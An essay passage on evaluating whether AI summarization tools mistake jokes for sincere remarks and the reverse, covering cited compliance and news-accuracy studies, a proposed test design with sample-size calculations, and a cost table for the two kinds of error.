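OpenAI measures whether its models follow its rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested them with 596 prompts and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts for each, so the test can't give a reliable score for any single rule. It reports no score for handling jokes. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, proposes that developers report regularly on every behavior in their published rules, including results from monitoring after release. These reports could reasonably include misread remarks.

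The EBU's toolkit is the most detailed guidance from publishers. It sorts mistakes into 38 types, such as altered quotations and misattributed opinions, but none is specifically about jokes. It mentions satire as an example of an unsuitable source, as when Perplexity linked to the Dutch satirical site De Speld in an answer about Elon Musk. That category doesn't fit a quip in an otherwise serious interview, where the source is suitable but the AI tool has misinterpreted one line. The EBU could easily add a 39th type for non-literal remarks.

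It's too early to say whether the toolkit has helped. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from an association of international broadcasters, mentions some improvement since the BBC's first study, but that came before the toolkit existed. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the share for any other assistant. This was largely because of poor sourcing, and an assistant can't begin the procedure if it loses track of its sources.

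### A test with the authors' own labels

A proper test needs remarks whose meaning is known, and the speakers are the best judges of that. Researchers could ask experts to submit things they have said in public, as Oprea and Magdy did with Twitter users. Each expert would say whether the remark was sincere, joking or somewhere between, and what they would have said if asked to be careful. Unlike the Twitter study, this one should include well-known people. To discourage experts from reclassifying embarrassing forecasts as jokes, researchers could promise anonymity and favor recent remarks that nobody has criticized yet.

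If a test uses only real remarks, a model could pass by relying on length or vocabulary, since jokes and sincere statements may differ in either. Researchers should therefore add pairs in which the expert's words are identical and only the context differs, as Tamás and colleagues did with short stories. For example, "ninety-nine percent" might follow a comedian's question in one transcript and a 20-minute argument in the other. New or private material is better than famous lines, since a model may have read years of commentary on Altman's quip.

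The tool should then summarize the transcript as usual, without being asked whether the remark is a joke, because the question would remind it to consider that possibility. Graders who know the author's label would put each result in one of four groups: reported as sincere, reported as non-literal, reported as uncertain, or left out. An AI model could do most of the grading, and it wouldn't need to be good at spotting jokes if it had the author's label. Guo and Wolfe's grader scored each answer five times and used the median, and people first checked its instructions against sample answers that they had labeled by hand.

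The two most important rates are the share of jokes that a tool takes literally and the share of sincere remarks that it dismisses as jokes. Researchers should calculate both separately for alarmed and reassuring remarks. Suppose a tool dismisses 10% of sincere warnings and 2% of sincere reassurances. If there are equally many of each, its overall rate of false dismissals is only 6%, but its summaries will consistently make experts sound calmer than they are.

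A tool could score perfectly on both rates by adding "may have been joking" to every remark or omitting them all, so the test must also report how often the tool hedges and how often it leaves a remark out. A good tool should hedge mostly on remarks that their authors placed between joking and sincere.

The number of remarks depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an error rate *p* and a margin of *d* either side, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

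n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004 = 456, or about 460 remarks to measure one rate. Measuring both rates for both directions of opinion takes four groups of 460, or 1,840 remarks. Groups of that size would also give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 5% and 10%.

If the true rate is 20%, the same two-point margin takes about 1,540 remarks. A study also needs more remarks if it takes several from each speaker, because remarks by one person resemble each other. With five remarks per speaker and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, 460 remarks would give only about as much information as 256 independent ones (460 / 1.8). Running the same remark through a tool ten times shows how erratic the tool is, but it doesn't add any remarks.

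Collecting the jokes will be the hard part. If 3% of experts' remarks are jokes, researchers would have to read about 15,000 remarks to find 460 jokes, so they will need to ask for jokes directly. A smaller pilot with 100 remarks in each group would measure a 5% error rate to within roughly four percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a tool that makes this mistake occasionally from one that makes it a third of the time.

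Researchers could also use the material to compare the three policies. They would give each reader either a bare quotation, an interpreted version or a summary without the remark, ask what the speaker believes, and compare the answers with what the speaker said.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

A test gives two error rates, one for jokes reported as sincere and one for sincere statements dismissed as jokes. There is no general rule for weighing one against the other. A newspaper that prints a named founder's joke as her forecast has misrepresented her and may have to apologize, while one that mistakes her forecast for a joke mostly just misses a story. For a government team looking for early warnings, reading too many jokes wastes some staff time, but dismissing a sincere warning from inside an AI company could mean missing a real danger.

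Let *p* be the probability that a remark is sincere, *L* the loss from taking a joke literally, and *D* the loss from dismissing a sincere remark as a joke. Reporting the remark as sincere has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and reporting it as a joke has an expected loss of pD. Admitting uncertainty also has a loss, *H*, because it takes up space and tells the reader less. The tool should pick the option with the lowest expected loss. The losses in this table are invented, with *H* set at 0.5.

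| Use | L | D | Report as a joke | Say it's uncertain | Report as sincere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper profile | 4 | 1 | p below 50% | 50 to 87.5% | above 87.5% |
| Search for early warnings | 1 | 9 | p below 5.6% | 5.6 to 50% | above 50% |

There was a 10% chance that the founder meant "ninety-nine percent" sincerely. The newspaper should report the remark as a joke, and the warning team should see it marked as uncertain.

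A single product can need both settings. If someone texts that a hike almost killed them and the summary takes it literally, their family is terrified for a few minutes. But someone could die if a summary treats a sincere text about wanting to die as a figure of speech, so *D* is enormous for such messages and the phone should show the original words.

A general chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking or why. Given the numbers in the table, it would have to express uncertainty about every remark with a *p* between 5.6 and 87.5% to satisfy both users, and people who see that many warnings will probably stop reading them. Asking what the summary is for would often be less trouble.
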